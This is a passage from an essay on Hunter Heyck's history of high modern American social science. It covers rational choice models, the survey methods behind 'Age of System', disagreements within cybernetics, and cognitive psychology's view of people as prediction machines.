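Rational choice theory seems a harder fit because it starts from individuals and their preferences, but it can also explain outcomes by the structure of a situation. Suppose two firms each earn $10 million if both keep their prices high and $5 million if both cut them. If only one cuts, it earns $15 million and the other earns $2 million. Each firm earns more by cutting whatever its rival does, so both cut. Replacing the managers with others who also want the highest profit would not change this result, but changing the payoffs could. Like other models, this example leaves out nearly everything about the firms to make the consequences of a few relationships clear.

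In *Age of System*, Heyck supplements close readings of key texts with a survey of more than 1,800 journal articles, because famous theories cannot show how most researchers worked. A sample of this size can reveal large changes. If Heyck had divided 1,800 articles evenly among five disciplines and three decades, each discipline would have 120 articles per decade, and a share of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Samples of 120 would easily reveal a rise in modeling from 20 to 50 percent of articles, but could not reliably distinguish a discipline at 45 percent from one at 50 percent.

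Even a larger sample would not show whether authors who adopted a word had also adopted the idea behind it. Pooley found that scholars eager for Ford's money took up the label "behavioral sciences" even though nobody had defined it coherently. An author who wrote "system" in 1960 may have meant a set of equations or just wanted to sound up to date. The survey is therefore most persuasive where it counts practices, such as the use of a mathematical model, and where close reading supports the count.

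### One worldview or several?

Ronald Kline's article "How Disunity Matters to the History of Cybernetics", which IsisCB lists under 2020, gives reason to doubt that a single worldview can cover Parsons's theory of society, Rostow's stages of growth and Simon's computer programs. Kline compares Simon, George Miller, Parsons and the political scientist Karl Deutsch with the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. All five drew on cybernetics, but they chose different versions of it, and Kline asks what was at stake in each choice.

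The differences could be deep. An engineer who studies a thermostat watches it correct the temperature from outside the system, whereas a family therapist's questions change how the family behaves. Heinz von Foerster and others developed a "second-order" cybernetics that included the observer in the system, which makes it harder to defend treating the analyst of the bus service as detached.

Kline's article disputes the idea of a unified cybernetics, so it bears on Heyck's thesis only indirectly. Heyck can accept that these scholars built different models and still argue that they shared the habit of looking for systems. But this defense limits how much his thesis explains. The bureaucratic worldview may explain why Simon and Parsons both saw organized systems everywhere, but it cannot explain why Simon wrote computer programs and Parsons wrote general theories of society.

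The end of the period is also blurred, because the approach that succeeded high modern social science developed partly within it. Clifford Geertz became the best-known champion of an anthropology that interprets a culture's meanings instead of searching for general laws. Zampieri and Bortolini point out that he had been one of Parsons's most esteemed students, though he looks like a natural opponent of high modern social science. The essays in his famous 1973 collection date back to 1957, when high modern social science was at its height.

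Bryson calls *Age of System* "insightful and erudite" and essential reading for historians of the human sciences. He suggests that it can serve as a sequel to Dorothy Ross's *The Origins of American Social Science* (1991), a history of how the modern disciplines formed. Heyck calls his book a "prequel" to Daniel Rodgers's *Age of Fracture* (2011), which describes how American thinkers in the last quarter of the twentieth century turned from large structures to individual choice.

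### People as prediction machines

Heyck returned to psychology in *Cognitive Psychology During the Cold War Era, 1955–1975*, a 2022 encyclopedia chapter. It describes a "high modern" style of psychology built around a new model of human beings. Older theories had explained behavior by the past, through habits, instincts, drives or learned responses to a stimulus. The new psychologists saw people as prediction machines, whose past experience mattered mainly because it shaped what they expected.

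If a driver slows down before a blind corner, a behaviorist would say that earlier drives had trained the driver to brake at the sight of a corner. A cognitive psychologist would say that the driver imagines an oncoming car and slows down to avoid it. The cognitive account more easily explains why the same driver does not slow down after hearing on the radio that the police have closed the road to oncoming traffic. Similarly, the listeners in George Miller's research on language used what they knew to predict the next word.

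The chapter makes the universal man of *Age of System* more specific. It also sharpens a worry Heyck raises in the book, that the new theories implied a troubling similarity between humans and machines. If people are devices for making predictions, someone who controls the information they receive can steer their choices. Barnard's executives and Simon's administrators already worked this way, so Heyck connects the new model of human beings with questions about individual liberty.

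Other historians have taken up parts of this work. Pooley uses "high modern social science" to date the decline of the "behavioral sciences" label. *No Operation in an Academic Ivory Tower* (2020), an essay on social research during the Second World War, names Heyck among the scholars who have renewed interest in collaborative and interdisciplinary research. It traces the turn to team research to the war and stresses that the teams were overwhelmingly white and male, which raises the question of who got to define the universal man.

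Heyck's vocabulary has not displaced the older language of the Cold War, which still appears in the title of Michael Pettit's *Governed by Affect: Hot Cognition and the End of Cold War Psychology* (reviewed in Boddice 2025). Pettit follows psychology from the 1940s to the present and emphasizes American imperialism, militarism and neoliberalism, which Heyck's history of organizations leaves in the background.
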